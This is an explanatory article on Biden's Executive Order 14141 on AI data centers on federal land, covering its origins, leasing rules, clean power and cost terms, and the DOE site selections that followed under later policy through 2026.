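# Executive Order 14141: Biden's January 2025 plan for AI data centers on federal land

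## How the order came to be written

Executive Order 14141, "Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", was President Joe Biden's plan to get the largest AI data centers built on federal land. Biden signed it on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025. The order told the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Department of Defense (DoD) to choose sites on land they manage and lease them to private companies. The companies would build data centers powerful enough to train frontier models, which are AI models that roughly match or surpass the state of the art. They would pay all the costs, bring new low-carbon electricity and accept security terms, and federal agencies would speed up their permits. The full text runs to 21 pages in the *Federal Register* (2025).

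An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct how agencies use powers that Congress has already given them, such as which permits to handle first, what terms to put in a lease, and what to study and by when. It cannot appropriate money, amend a statute or bind a later president, who can revoke it. Under the usual provisions in Section 11, agencies had to act within existing law and with whatever money Congress had provided, and nobody gained a right to enforce the order in court. Biden signed the order in his last week in office, so its obvious weakness was that his successor could revoke it. On the day of the signing, Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* noted that the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI policies.

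### The problem as officials saw it

Officials explained their reasons in the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), a 14-page paper on power and permitting released with the order. DOE expected data centers to use roughly 7 to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028, up from about 4.4 percent in 2023. Estimates for 2030 vary widely. The Electric Power Research Institute put data centers at 9 percent of national demand, while the bank Wells Fargo expected AI's consumption alone to rise from 8 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 652 in 2030. The assessment attributes part of the variation to companies keeping their training plans private, and adds that the leading developers' internal forecasts were even higher.

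The grid could not keep up with even the modest forecasts. Before a new power plant can connect, the grid operator has to study what upgrades the connection needs, and projects wait in a queue for that study. Plants built between 2000 and 2007 typically went from request to operation in under two years, but the median for plants finished in 2023 was five years. Data center companies were asking for connections of 300 to 1,000 megawatts within one to three years. A company that wanted both a data center and a new plant to power it could therefore expect to finish the building long before the power arrived, and permits could add years to the wait. *Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly* (Parvini, 2025) quoted Tarun Chhabra, the White House coordinator for technology and national security, as saying that by around 2028 developers would want single sites of up to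 five gigawatts for training, five times the largest connections in that range.

The fear was that companies would go wherever power was easier to get. The assessment lists the power subsidies, permit exemptions and financial incentives that other countries were offering, and cites forecasts of 15 to 25 percent annual growth in the Saudi and Emirati data center markets. Chhabra warned that the United States could become dependent on other countries for access to AI tools, and section 1 of the order contains the same warning.

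This part of the case had the least evidence behind it. The assessment cites a Stanford index of national AI strength that puts the United States at 70 and China, in second place, at 40, and it gives no example of a frontier training run that had already moved abroad. Officials were arguing from precedent. In October, Lael Brainard, Biden's national economic advisor, had pointed to critical technologies that Americans developed but that moved offshore for lack of public support (Brainard 2024, *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*).

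### From the September meeting to the signing

The public record of how the order came about begins on 12 September 2024, when the White House hosted leaders of AI, cloud computing and power companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia attended, along with executives from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft and the heads of the power companies AES and Exelon. The officials present included Chief of Staff Jeff Zients, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, Brainard, and the secretaries of energy and commerce.

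The meeting produced a Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure, which the National Economic Council, the National Security Council and the office of Deputy Chief of Staff Bruce Reed led jointly. It was to coordinate policy across agencies and work out what the government could do under existing law and where it would need Congress. The White House announced smaller steps the same day. The Army Corps of Engineers would look for ready-made wetlands permits that data centers could use, DOE would set up a team to help data center owners find clean energy, and the Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates reviews of large projects, would draw up timetables. Sections 6 and 9 of the order include versions of several of these steps. The September announcement did not include leasing federal land, which became the order's central measure.

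Six weeks later, on 24 October 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25. One of its main concerns is how national security agencies should use AI, but section 3.1 covers the country's computing base, and two of its instructions lead directly to the order. In 3.1(e)(iv), Biden made the Chief of Staff's office responsible for streamlining permits, approvals and incentives for AI infrastructure, including the clean power, transmission lines and fiber links that support it. In 3.1(c)(iii), he gave the National Economic Council 180 days to coordinate an assessment of the American AI industry's competitive position. Brainard promised further steps "in the coming months".

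That second instruction produced the assessment. The 180-day deadline fell on 22 April 2025, three months after Biden's term ended, so the Council's staff had to finish early to complete it before he left office. They covered power and permitting but largely left out the memorandum's other suggested subjects, such as capital and skilled workers. Their recommendations include reusing the grid connections of closed coal plants and expanding the types of projects that need only the shortest environmental review. The recommendations again omit leasing federal land.

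The order cites NSM-25 in sections 2(a), 2(b) and 4(h)(vii). The first two citations are statements of principle, but under 4(h)(vii) companies leasing federal land would have to support the memorandum's goals, including government access to their models for national security work.

The idea of building data centers on federal land became public through a leak. On 12 December, *White House weighing executive action to spur data centers* (Wolman and Chatterjee, 2024) reported that officials were discussing the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad emergency powers over industry. Two unnamed sources said an executive action could let data centers exceed pollution limits, open federal land to construction and give them priority access to available electricity. Robyn Patterson, a White House spokesperson, called the account "inaccurate" but did not specify on the record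 which parts.

Within days, on 15 December, the consumer group Public Citizen and more than 70 other organizations, among them the Sierra Club, Earthjustice and the Center for American Progress, wrote to Biden, Zients, Sullivan and Brainard in protest. Public Citizen's *Letter to White House on Fast Tracking of Data Centers* (2024) lists seven minimum conditions and uses the security case to argue for renewable energy. If the need really was urgent, the groups reasoned, the government should want the power source they considered quickest to build, cheapest and least exposed to fuel prices. They did not oppose speed itself, and said that federal leadership on permits and grid connections could do some good.

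Five Democratic senators followed with a letter on 17 December: Sheldon Whitehouse, Brian Schatz, Peter Welch, Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren. The letter, which Whitehouse's office posted online (U.S. Senate, 2024), asked Biden to uphold clean air and water standards and not to put technology companies' energy needs ahead of households'. The senators also worried that the benefits would go only to large companies that already control every layer of the AI business. Davidson (2024), in *Democrats tell White House to reverse course on data centers*, wrote that the plan might let companies get around environmental rules. The senators cited only Wolman and Chatterjee's article as evidence that the plan existed.

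By 10 January the description of the order had changed. Wolman (2025), in *Biden moves closer to executive order boosting data centers*, reported that it would speed up permits for data centers on federal land and encourage geothermal and nuclear power. Biden signed the order four days later. Its text does not mention the Defense Production Act or allow anyone to exceed a pollution limit. It is hard to know whether the letters were the reason. Patterson had disputed the first report before either letter went out, and the sources may have been describing one option among several.

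Both documents show signs of haste. The assessment says Biden signed NSM-25 "last month", but the memorandum was almost three months old; the sentence probably dates from November. The order gives the correct date for Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, in section 2(b) (30 October 2023) but the wrong one in section 4(h)(iv) (1 November 2023). Section 9(h) gives the data center task force's start date as 29 October 2024, which was the date of a later task force meeting where the White House and grid experts discussed the nearly 2,600 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect to the grid. A more substantive error is in section 4(h)(iii), the clause on who pays for clean power. It refers to subsection (g)(ii), which concerns plans for AI training, but the drafters must have meant (h)(ii), the clean power requirement.

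### What the critics asked for and what they got

| Demand | Who made it | What the signed order contains |
|---|---|---|
| Only renewable sources for new power | Public Citizen | New "clean power", a category that includes nuclear plants and fossil plants capturing at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide (3(e), 4(h)(ii)) |
| Technology companies pay for the new power | Public Citizen; senators in similar terms | Yes, on federal sites (2(d), 4(h)(iii)) |
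| Support for a federal energy ruling against shifting costs to consumers when data centers take over existing plants' output | Public Citizen | No mention of the ruling; a DOE report on electricity prices and an instruction to keep bills low (5(a), 5(d)) |
| No waivers or other regulatory benefits for data centers that rely on gas | Public Citizen | No waivers, but no exclusion from faster permitting either (9(a)) |
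| "Voice and choice" for local communities | Public Citizen | Consultation (4(k), 5(e)), without a veto |
| Good jobs and the right to organize | Public Citizen | A factor in choosing winning bids (4(g)(viii)), absent from the required lease terms |
| Strong commitments, by contract if possible | Public Citizen | Lease terms (4(h)), in leases that the next administration would have to sign |
| Clean air and water standards upheld | Senators | Faster handling of permits under the existing statutes (7(c), 7(d)) |
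| Room for smaller companies | Senators | At least one winning bid from a group of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified one applied (4(g)) |

The senators got more of what they wanted than the advocacy groups did, partly because they had asked for less. According to Parvini, Whitehouse praised the order but doubted that Trump would carry it out. Some liberal groups still found its environmental protections too weak, and the text supports their criticism on gas. The clean power condition in section 4(h)(ii) applies only to companies on federal sites. Section 9(a) has agencies across the country assign dedicated staff to speed permits for "AI infrastructure", which section 3(c) defines to include power plants of any kind, so a gas-powered data center in Texas would have qualified. The only offsetting provision is the principle in section 2(c) that new clean generation must match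 new AI construction, which agencies had to follow "as appropriate".

Section 9(j) of the order gave DOE 60 days to publish draft requirements for AI data centers to report on subjects including water use. Parvini was therefore mistaken in reporting, on the day of the signing, that Biden could have told agencies to collect information on data centers' water use but had not.

### The AI diffusion rule and section 10

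The day before the signing, the Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule, a Commerce Department regulation that addressed the same fear by limiting exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 close allies could buy without restriction. Most other countries faced a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips for ordinary buyers, but companies that met strict security standards could apply for a trusted status that let them build abroad on a larger scale.

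For American companies, that status limited how much AI computing power they could place abroad. The limits are in paragraph 6 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, published by BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau. A US company with the trusted status may place no more than 50 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States, no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any single country beyond them. So a company with 100 units of computing power had to keep at least 50 in the United States. It could put the other 50 in Britain and Japan, or 25 there and 25 spread over at least four countries outside the close allies.

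The White House promoted this as "keeping frontier training at home", but paragraph 7 also allows companies to train the most advanced models in the allied countries.

The order never names the diffusion rule, but Parvini and Roll Call both discussed the order alongside the rule's chip limits in their accounts of the signing. The White House had invited the comparison. Its announcement of the rule on 13 January warned against offshoring AI, and on 14 January Biden called the effects of these systems "too important to be offshored". The policies were also linked in practice, because under the rule's 50 percent limit, a company already at its quota could add a unit of computing power abroad only by adding one at home. If it had to wait five years for electricity in Virginia, the rule would slow its growth everywhere. Faster building on federal land would have reduced some of that delay.

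Section 10 adds an international component to the order. The State Department had 90 days to draft a plan for working with allies and partners on "trusted AI infrastructure around the world", covering investment, permitting, security and clean power, and a year to report on the results. The National Security Advisor had 120 days to convene agencies on exports of advanced nuclear technology. This matches the diffusion rule's treatment of allies, particularly its provision that governments could double their chip caps by aligning their export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with Washington's. The preference for keeping frontier training in the United States comes from section 1 and the export quota, not from section 10.

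On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. In one attempt to do so, described in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. GAO, Congress's audit office, took up the rule's status that May. Its *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) also found no formal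 rescission.

It is less clear what happened to NSM-25. The policy tracker AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* lists it as enacted, which means that Biden issued it but doesn't show whether anything has replaced it since. The 50 percent limit was still in an unofficial copy of the regulations, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, on 26 August 2026, thirteen months after Trump revoked Executive Order 14141.

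## Leasing federal land for frontier AI data centers

The leasing program in section 4 was open only to builders of a "frontier AI data center". Section 3(m) of the Federal Register text defines this as an AI data center "capable of being used to develop, within a reasonable time ..." a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art at the time of its development, in either performance or the computing resources used to develop it.

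A cluster on which a company trains leading models clearly qualifies as a frontier AI data center. A large center that only serves finished models to users would also qualify if its chips and the network between them were good enough for frontier training, because the test is what the center could do. Otherwise it would be an ordinary "AI data center" under section 3(b), which covers operating AI as well as developing it. In practice, the application rules would probably have excluded a company that only wanted to serve models, because applicants had to submit a plan under section 4(e) for the frontier training they would do at the site.

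A data center could stop meeting the order's definition during its lease. Suppose one opens at the end of 2027, able to train that year's best models, but cannot train the best models of 2030. Read literally, section 3(m) would no longer cover it. The order does not say what would then happen to the lease. Several lease terms, including the clean power requirement in section 4(h)(ii), apply to operating a "frontier AI data center", so they might no longer bind the tenant. A careful government lawyer would have written each lease to bind the tenant for its full length, even if the center stopped meeting the definition.

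The order sets no threshold in megawatts or computing power, although the White House promoted the program as one for "gigawatt-scale" data centers. The only indication of scale in section 4 is a preference, in 4(b)(iii), for power plant sites near transmission lines with a gigawatt of spare capacity. The order could have used the reporting thresholds from Executive Order 14110, which were 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster.

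The phrase "reasonable time frame" works partly as a size threshold. A cluster with a tenth of the chips needs roughly ten times as long for the same training run, so a three-month run would take two and a half years, and by then the resulting model is unlikely to match the newest ones. But performance alone is enough to qualify, so a developer with a much more efficient training method could have met the definition with a modest building. This flexible definition does not go out of date as a fixed number would, but a company planning a 200-megawatt center could not have told from the text whether it was eligible.

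### From a list of sites to a lease

Section 4(a) directed DOE and DoD to each identify, by 28 February 2025, at least three sites, "if possible", that could hold a frontier AI data center and the clean power plants to serve it. The sites had to be suitable for having both built and running by the end of 2027. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) describes the objective as six data centers, fully permitted by the end of 2025. That is a fair reading of the ambition, but section 4 did not guarantee any data centers.

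Section 4(a) lists ten characteristics that the departments should look for. Most of them would have shortened the wait for power or permits:

- suitable terrain and soil, with access to fast telecommunications lines
- high-voltage transmission nearby, ideally with unused capacity
- planned power plants nearby that already had a grid connection agreement but no buyer for their electricity
- distance from waters that would require federal permits
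- air that was not at risk of persistently failing national quality standards

The departments were to favor sites where a data center would do little harm to local health, resources and wildlife, where the cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than the national average, and where communities wanted to host one. A site also had to be free of competing national security uses.

Section 4(d) then required each department to determine that a site was available for lease and that the department had the authority to lease it. A site that met both conditions was "cleared". Clearance did not include environmental review, which came later.

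The Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management (BLM) was to identify land for additional clean power plants by 15 March, with enough acreage to match the data centers' needs where feasible (4(b)). It would give priority to sites with power projects already planned or permitted and to land its own plans had set aside for solar or other clean energy. Interior was also to designate by that date, "if possible", at least five Priority Geothermal Zones, areas with high potential for geothermal power (4(c)). BLM's land is overwhelmingly in the West, so these measures could have helped a data center in Idaho far more than one in Kentucky.

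By 31 March, DOE and DoD were to announce the cleared sites and invite competing proposals, with the competition closing within 30 days (4(e)). A company had to choose a site and submit its construction timetable, its financing and technical plans, and its plans for training, labor standards, security and the eventual removal of the buildings. Few companies could have prepared all this from scratch in 30 days, and Gibson Dunn advised interested clients to consider compiling the information in advance.

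The departments were to announce any winners by 30 June (4(g)). Winners could apply for federal permits and, under a framework that each department had to write by the same date, for a lease (4(h)). A developer could own the buildings on federal land and let another company run them. The leases would set targets of starting construction by 1 January 2026 and reaching full operation by 31 December 2027.

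### How the departments were to choose winners

Section 4(g) lists 16 criteria for selecting applicants but doesn't weight them. They include secured financing, the quality of the AI training plans, the skill of the applicant's AI staff, experience with similar construction, and plans to keep other customers' electricity and water bills from rising. Two criteria directly concern market power, namely how a selection would affect competition in AI and whether the applicant had already won another federal site.

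DOE and DoD also had to consult the Attorney General about how their choices would affect competition. The order only "encouraged" the chair of the Federal Trade Commission to take part, because section 3(a) excludes independent regulators such as the commission from the order's definition of an agency.

The strongest provision for smaller companies required the departments to select one proposal from a consortium of two or more small or medium-sized organizations, if any such proposal qualified. The order lists measures of size, such as market value and revenue, but gives no figures for "small" or "medium-sized". It offered these groups technical assistance but no money, and raising money would have been the obstacle. At DOE's later project in Paducah, Kentucky, a 1.8-gigawatt campus and its power supply are priced at more than $100 billion. A consortium of small companies could have raised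 that much only with very large outside backers, and it would still have had to compete on secured financing, the first of the 16 criteria.

### The legal power to lease

The Constitution gives Congress control of federal property, so the departments had to lease under existing statutes, which differ considerably.

| Agency | Main statute | Length | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD | 10 U.S.C. 2667 | Five years, or longer if the military department finds that this promotes national defense or the public interest | At least fair market value, in cash or in kind |
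| DOE | 42 U.S.C. 7256, part of the DOE Organization Act | Ten years, with an option to renew for longer if this promotes national security or the public interest | May be below fair market value |
| DOE | 42 U.S.C. 2201(g), part of the Atomic Energy Act | No fixed limit | No fixed rule |
| BLM | 43 U.S.C. 1761 to 1771, on rights of way | A "reasonable" term for the project | Generally fair market value |

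A company will not spend billions of dollars on a building it may have to leave in five years, so in practice a DoD lease would have needed the finding that allows a longer term. The military can also normally revoke its leases at any time, and waiving that right requires a similar finding.

DOE's leasing provision in 42 U.S.C. 7256 covers only land that the government acquired, that DOE does not currently need, and that lies at a facility due for closure or reconfiguration. It therefore fits a shut uranium plant much better than a working laboratory, for which DOE would rely on the Atomic Energy Act. Some DOE land is public land that Interior has withdrawn from general use. Projects there need approval from both Interior and DOE, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes in *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands*. Section 4(h)(iii) of the order was stricter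 on rent than DOE's statute, requiring developers to pay fair market value.

These limits explain much of the order's cautious wording. The departments were to offer the cleared sites, "if any", and announce "any" winning proposals. Most selection criteria and lease terms applied only as far as they were consistent with law and the two secretaries thought they served national defense, national security or the public interest. Some of this wording is standard, but together it meant that a secretary who reviewed the land in good faith, cleared no site and picked no winner would have complied with section 4. No disappointed company could have sued under the order. The program therefore depended on whether officials wanted it to work, and from 20 January 2025 those officials answered to Trump.

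### DOE's April 2025 request and the July site choices

DOE took a first step toward leasing on 7 April 2025, while the order was still in force, by issuing a request for information that named 16 possible sites. This was a week after the section 4(e) deadline for announcing sites and opening the competition. The sites ranged from working laboratories such as Argonne and Los Alamos to the former uranium enrichment plants at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio. Companies had until 7 May to comment on the sites, the power supply and possible lease terms. The request only gathered views for a later competition, so companies could not win a lease by responding.

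Perkins Coie connected the request to two of Trump's orders, Executive Order 14179 on AI and Executive Order 14156 on a national energy emergency, and described it as "largely consistent" with Biden's order. Utility Dive also noted the resemblance. Both observed that DOE had dropped the requirement for clean power.

The dates are the best evidence that DOE was working from Biden's plan. DOE aimed to enable construction by the end of 2025 and start operations by the end of 2027, the same deadlines as in section 4(a). Two administrations would be unlikely to choose the same pair of very tight deadlines independently. The offer of DOE land is weaker evidence, because Trump's officials might have made it anyway and the idea was not new in January 2025. Under an earlier Biden program, Cleanup to Clean Energy, DOE had identified 35,000 acres at five former nuclear weapons sites and selected solar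 projects for Savannah River, Idaho and Nevada.

After July 2025, the leasing effort had a much weaker connection to Biden's order. On 23 July, Trump revoked that order and signed Executive Order 14318, which, according to the law firm Pillsbury, told DOE and Interior to make land available for data centers needing more than 100 megawatts of new power. The next day DOE chose four sites from its April list: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah, and Savannah River in South Carolina. *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) presents the choice as part of the Trump administration's plan. The competitions and selections that followed rest on that policy and on the older leasing statutes. At most, they kept the list of candidate sites from Biden's order and its general method of offering land to private builders by competition.

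### The sites in late 2026

On 30 September 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, opened a competition to lease land at Savannah River. NNSA (2025) tied the competition to Trump's orders on AI and energy. Ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres were available, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*. In its request for proposals, NNSA described a long-term lease under which the tenant would finance, build, run and eventually decommission the project, much like the arrangement in Biden's order.

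NNSA (2026) announced on 20 July 2026 that it had selected Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease in phases. The planned project is a one-gigawatt data center with two gigawatts of power generation on the site. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that it would run on natural gas at first and on advanced nuclear power later. BTW Media stresses that the selection is not a final award of the lease. Permits, security reviews and the grid connection were still to come. Van Brimmer's *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (2026) counts 12 data center projects along the river, including this one, which was still at the planning stage in December 2026.

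Paducah has the larger project. DOE asked for offers in November 2025 and announced on 29 July 2026 that it had selected the investment firm Brookfield to develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus. NextEra Energy would build two gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage at or near the site. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) announces a selection and a partnership but not a signed lease, and Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power agreement. The plant closed in 2013, but DOE expects the cleanup to last until 2065, so demolition and groundwater treatment would continue at the site for decades alongside the data center.

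Portsmouth was on the April 2025 list and was not among the four sites chosen that July, but DOE announced a project there in March 2026, four months before it announced the one at Paducah. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) calls the two projects similar, and DOE says the Paducah project builds on the Portsmouth partnership model. Oak Ridge and Idaho were further behind. Both had reached the request-for-proposals stage, but the ABC News article, which covers Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River, mentions no developer for either.

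Neither the Paducah nor the Savannah River plan looks much like what Biden's order called for. Gas plants without carbon capture would have failed its clean power condition. Brookfield and Amentum do not train frontier models, so each would have needed a partner that did in order to submit a credible training plan. The schedule has slipped by years as well:

| Step | Date in Biden's order | What DOE did, largely under later policy |
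|---|---|---|
| Announce sites | 31 March 2025 | 16 candidates on 7 April 2025; four chosen on 24 July 2025 |
| Invite proposals | 31 March 2025 | Savannah River, 30 September 2025; Paducah, November 2025 |
| Announce winners | 30 June 2025 | Savannah River, 20 July 2026; Paducah, 29 July 2026 |
| Full operation | 31 December 2027 (target) | Paducah construction due to finish in 2031 |

The order allowed three months between inviting proposals and naming winners. DOE took about eight months at Paducah and almost ten at Savannah River, under an administration that strongly favored building and had dropped the clean power condition. Biden's schedule was probably unrealistic for any administration.

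Executive Order 14318 lets the Secretary of Defense offer land on military bases to data center projects that serve the military's energy and infrastructure needs. In October 2025, the Air Force invited proposals for sites at five bases. For BLM land, the order replaced a search for clean power sites with a broader instruction to the Interior Department to open land to data centers and their supporting equipment, including gas turbines.

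## What developers had to pay, supply and accept

A company that wanted a federal site would have faced two sets of conditions. Section 4(g) lists the 16 factors that DOE and DoD would have weighed in choosing among applicants, and a strong answer on one could make up for a weak answer on another. Section 4(h) lists ten lease terms that would have bound the company for as long as it held the land.

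| Clause | Subject | What the lease would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 4(h)(i) | Schedule | Target dates for starting construction and reaching full operation |
| 4(h)(ii) | Clean power | Enough new clean power, matched hour by hour, whenever the data center runs |
| 4(h)(iii) | Costs | Payment of every cost the project causes, including other parties' costs |
| 4(h)(iv) | Security | Compliance with cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards |
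| 4(h)(v) | Model evaluation | A signed agreement with the AI Safety Institute on testing models |
| 4(h)(vi) | Investors | Reports on who provides money, and limits on anyone the two secretaries object to |
| 4(h)(vii) | National security use | Recurring assessments of models, and government access at market rates or better |
| 4(h)(viii) | Startups | A plan to offer spare computing power to small firms |
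| 4(h)(ix) | Other clean technology | A study of options such as geothermal power, long-duration storage and carbon capture |
| 4(h)(x) | Chips | A share of advanced chips made in the United States, or a plan to start using them |

The terms differ a good deal in strength. Clause (ix) requires a company only to "explore" its options. Clause (viii) requires a plan but exempts computing power dedicated to frontier training or allocated under another provision, so a company that used its whole data center for frontier training would have had no computing power to offer. In the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, released at the signing, Biden went further, promising that some of the new capacity "will also be committed for use by small businesses and startups".

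### Who would have paid

Clause (iii) names five costs that the developer would have had to cover:

- the agencies' work on environmental reviews
- the new clean power
- any transmission lines the data center needed
- the eventual removal of the buildings
- fair market rent, part of which the developer could pay in kind

These are only examples, and the general rule also covered costs that the work caused for transmission companies and "other entities not party to the contract". If a utility had to strengthen a substation for the project, the developer would have had to pay for it, even though the utility never signed the lease.

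The rule matters because a large new user can raise other customers' bills. Utilities generally fund upgrades from all their customers' bills, according to the Missoula Current. Suppose, as an invented example, a utility spends $60 million a year on new lines for a data center that buys a quarter of its electricity. If the utility spreads the cost evenly over every unit of electricity it sells, the data center pays $15 million and everyone else pays $45 million for lines they did not need. If the data center closes early, the other customers pay the full $60 million. Prices can also rise without any new equipment when demand in a regional market grows faster than supply.

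The opposite can also happen, since a data center that pays more than it costs to serve helps cover the fixed costs of the existing grid. But Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's office (2026) reported that the average residential electricity price rose 13 percent in the first nine months of 2025, and blamed both data centers and aging infrastructure. The figure does not show how much each contributed.

Clause (iii) covers equipment costs well, and the clean power clause would have limited the pressure on market prices by adding supply. Neither clause explicitly covers a data center that uses less power than planned.

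Section 5 relied mostly on advice, because states regulate what households pay for electricity. DOE had to report to the president on how AI data centers affect electricity prices, study the main data center regions and recommend rate designs (5(a)). The report was due within 180 days, by 13 July 2025, ten days before Trump revoked the order. DOE also had to help state regulators consider those designs (5(b)), including "clean transition tariffs", under which a large customer pays extra so that its utility can buy power from new clean plants. This advice applied to all data centers, not only those on federal land. Section 5 also called for research on data center efficiency (5(c)) and recommendations on involving nearby communities in choosing sites (5(e)).

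The Trump administration kept the principle that developers pay after the order ended, and has applied it far beyond federal land. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House on 4 March 2026, according to the EPA. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agree to build, bring or buy new power for their data centers and to pay for grid upgrades. They also agree to pay for the power and equipment that utilities bring online for them "whether they use the electricity or not", which fills the gap in clause (iii). The pledge has no clean power condition. It is also voluntary, according to ABC News' *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026), which reported that governors and electricity companies joined in July.

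Regulators have moved in the same direction. The law firm White & Case describes a DOE proposal to charge new users of 20 megawatts or more the full cost of the network upgrades they need. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, issued orders about large users to six regional grid operators. Construction Dive reports that the orders call for cost recovery agreements so that large users pay their share.

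Congress came close to endorsing the principle too. The Ratepayer Protection Act would make state regulators consider charging users of 100 megawatts or more the full added cost of serving them, with financial guarantees, though states could reject the idea (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, 2026). The House passed the bill by 417 to 3 on 16 September 2026 (Portuondo and Davidson, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*, 2026). Two weeks later it won 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed to advance. Democrats blocked it because they thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center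 cost shifts*, quoted analysts who expected the bill to "largely reinforce" rules that more and more states were already adopting.

### The clean power clause

Clause (ii) was the most demanding of the ten terms. Once the data center was operating, the developer had to have procured enough new clean power to meet the center's planned needs. That power also had to have "capacity value", match the center's electricity use hour by hour, and be deliverable to the site.

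The requirement that supply be "new" stops a company from buying the output of an existing nuclear plant and leaving the plant's former customers to rely on more gas power. The order does not define the word, so it is unclear whether restarting a closed reactor would count, as in Microsoft's deal at Three Mile Island. Capacity value is the amount of power that grid planners can count on from a plant when supplies are tightest. Even a large solar farm without batteries has a capacity value close to zero on a winter evening. Deliverability means that transmission lines can carry the power to the data center, so a developer could not supply a site in South Carolina just by signing a contract with a wind farm in Texas.

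Hourly matching is the hardest part. A hypothetical data center that draws a steady 1 gigawatt uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day, the same amount a 4-gigawatt solar farm produces at an average of 25 percent of its maximum output. If the company balances its totals over a year, it can call itself fully solar-powered, even though the solar farm produces nothing at night.

If all the solar output comes in ten hours, the data center uses 10 gigawatt-hours directly, and the other 14 have to be stored for the remaining 14 hours. If batteries return 85 percent of the energy they take in, the farm has to send them about 16.5 gigawatt-hours to get 14 back, and it needs to grow to about 4.4 gigawatts. That is enough only if every day is equally sunny. A few cloudy days in a row would require a larger farm, more storage or a second source such as wind.

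Without the storage, the data center takes those 14 gigawatt-hours from the grid every night. If efficient gas plants supply them, emitting roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the emissions are about 5,600 tonnes a night, or 2 million tonnes a year. The solar farm's daytime surplus may offset these emissions, as annual matching assumes, if the grid still burns gas at noon and the surplus displaces it. In a region that already has plenty of solar, the surplus mostly displaces other solar power, and the nighttime emissions remain.

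Paying for clean power in every hour would probably not have stopped a developer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that a data center built with Nvidia's H100 chips would have capital costs of about $11,250 per chip per year and electricity costs of about $552. Even if hourly matching doubled the price of power, the combined cost would rise by less than 5 percent. Leaving a chip idle for a year would waste about twenty times the added cost of electricity, so the clause would mainly have been a problem for developers if it delayed the opening.

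Nuclear power suits hourly matching best, because a reactor runs day and night and needs little storage. But the two newest reactors in the United States, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, were finished seven years late and $17 billion over budget, according to IFP, so no developer could have counted on a new reactor by the end of 2027.

Gas plants with carbon capture also supply steady power. A gas plant can take as little as three years to build, but turbines were scarce. In early 2025, IFP wrote that GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. The carbon capture industry was also stuck, because suppliers wanted firm orders before expanding and customers wanted proven suppliers before ordering. The plant would also have had to capture at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide over the year and store it permanently (3(e)). Even with 90 percent captured, a 1-gigawatt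 plant would release nearly 1,000 tonnes a day at the emission rate used above.

Geothermal power avoids some of these problems because it can use the oil industry's drilling crews and equipment. On IFP's figures, 1 gigawatt would take about 300 wells, and nobody had yet built an advanced geothermal plant close to that size. Solar or wind with a lot of storage was therefore the most likely way to meet the 2027 date, provided the site had room for it or a good connection to somewhere that did.

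### Security terms and access to models

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Clause (iv) would have required developers to protect weights, equipment and data under standards chosen by the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. The order does not specify which kinds of attackers the standards should stop, and a standard that keeps out ordinary criminals may do little against a foreign intelligence service.

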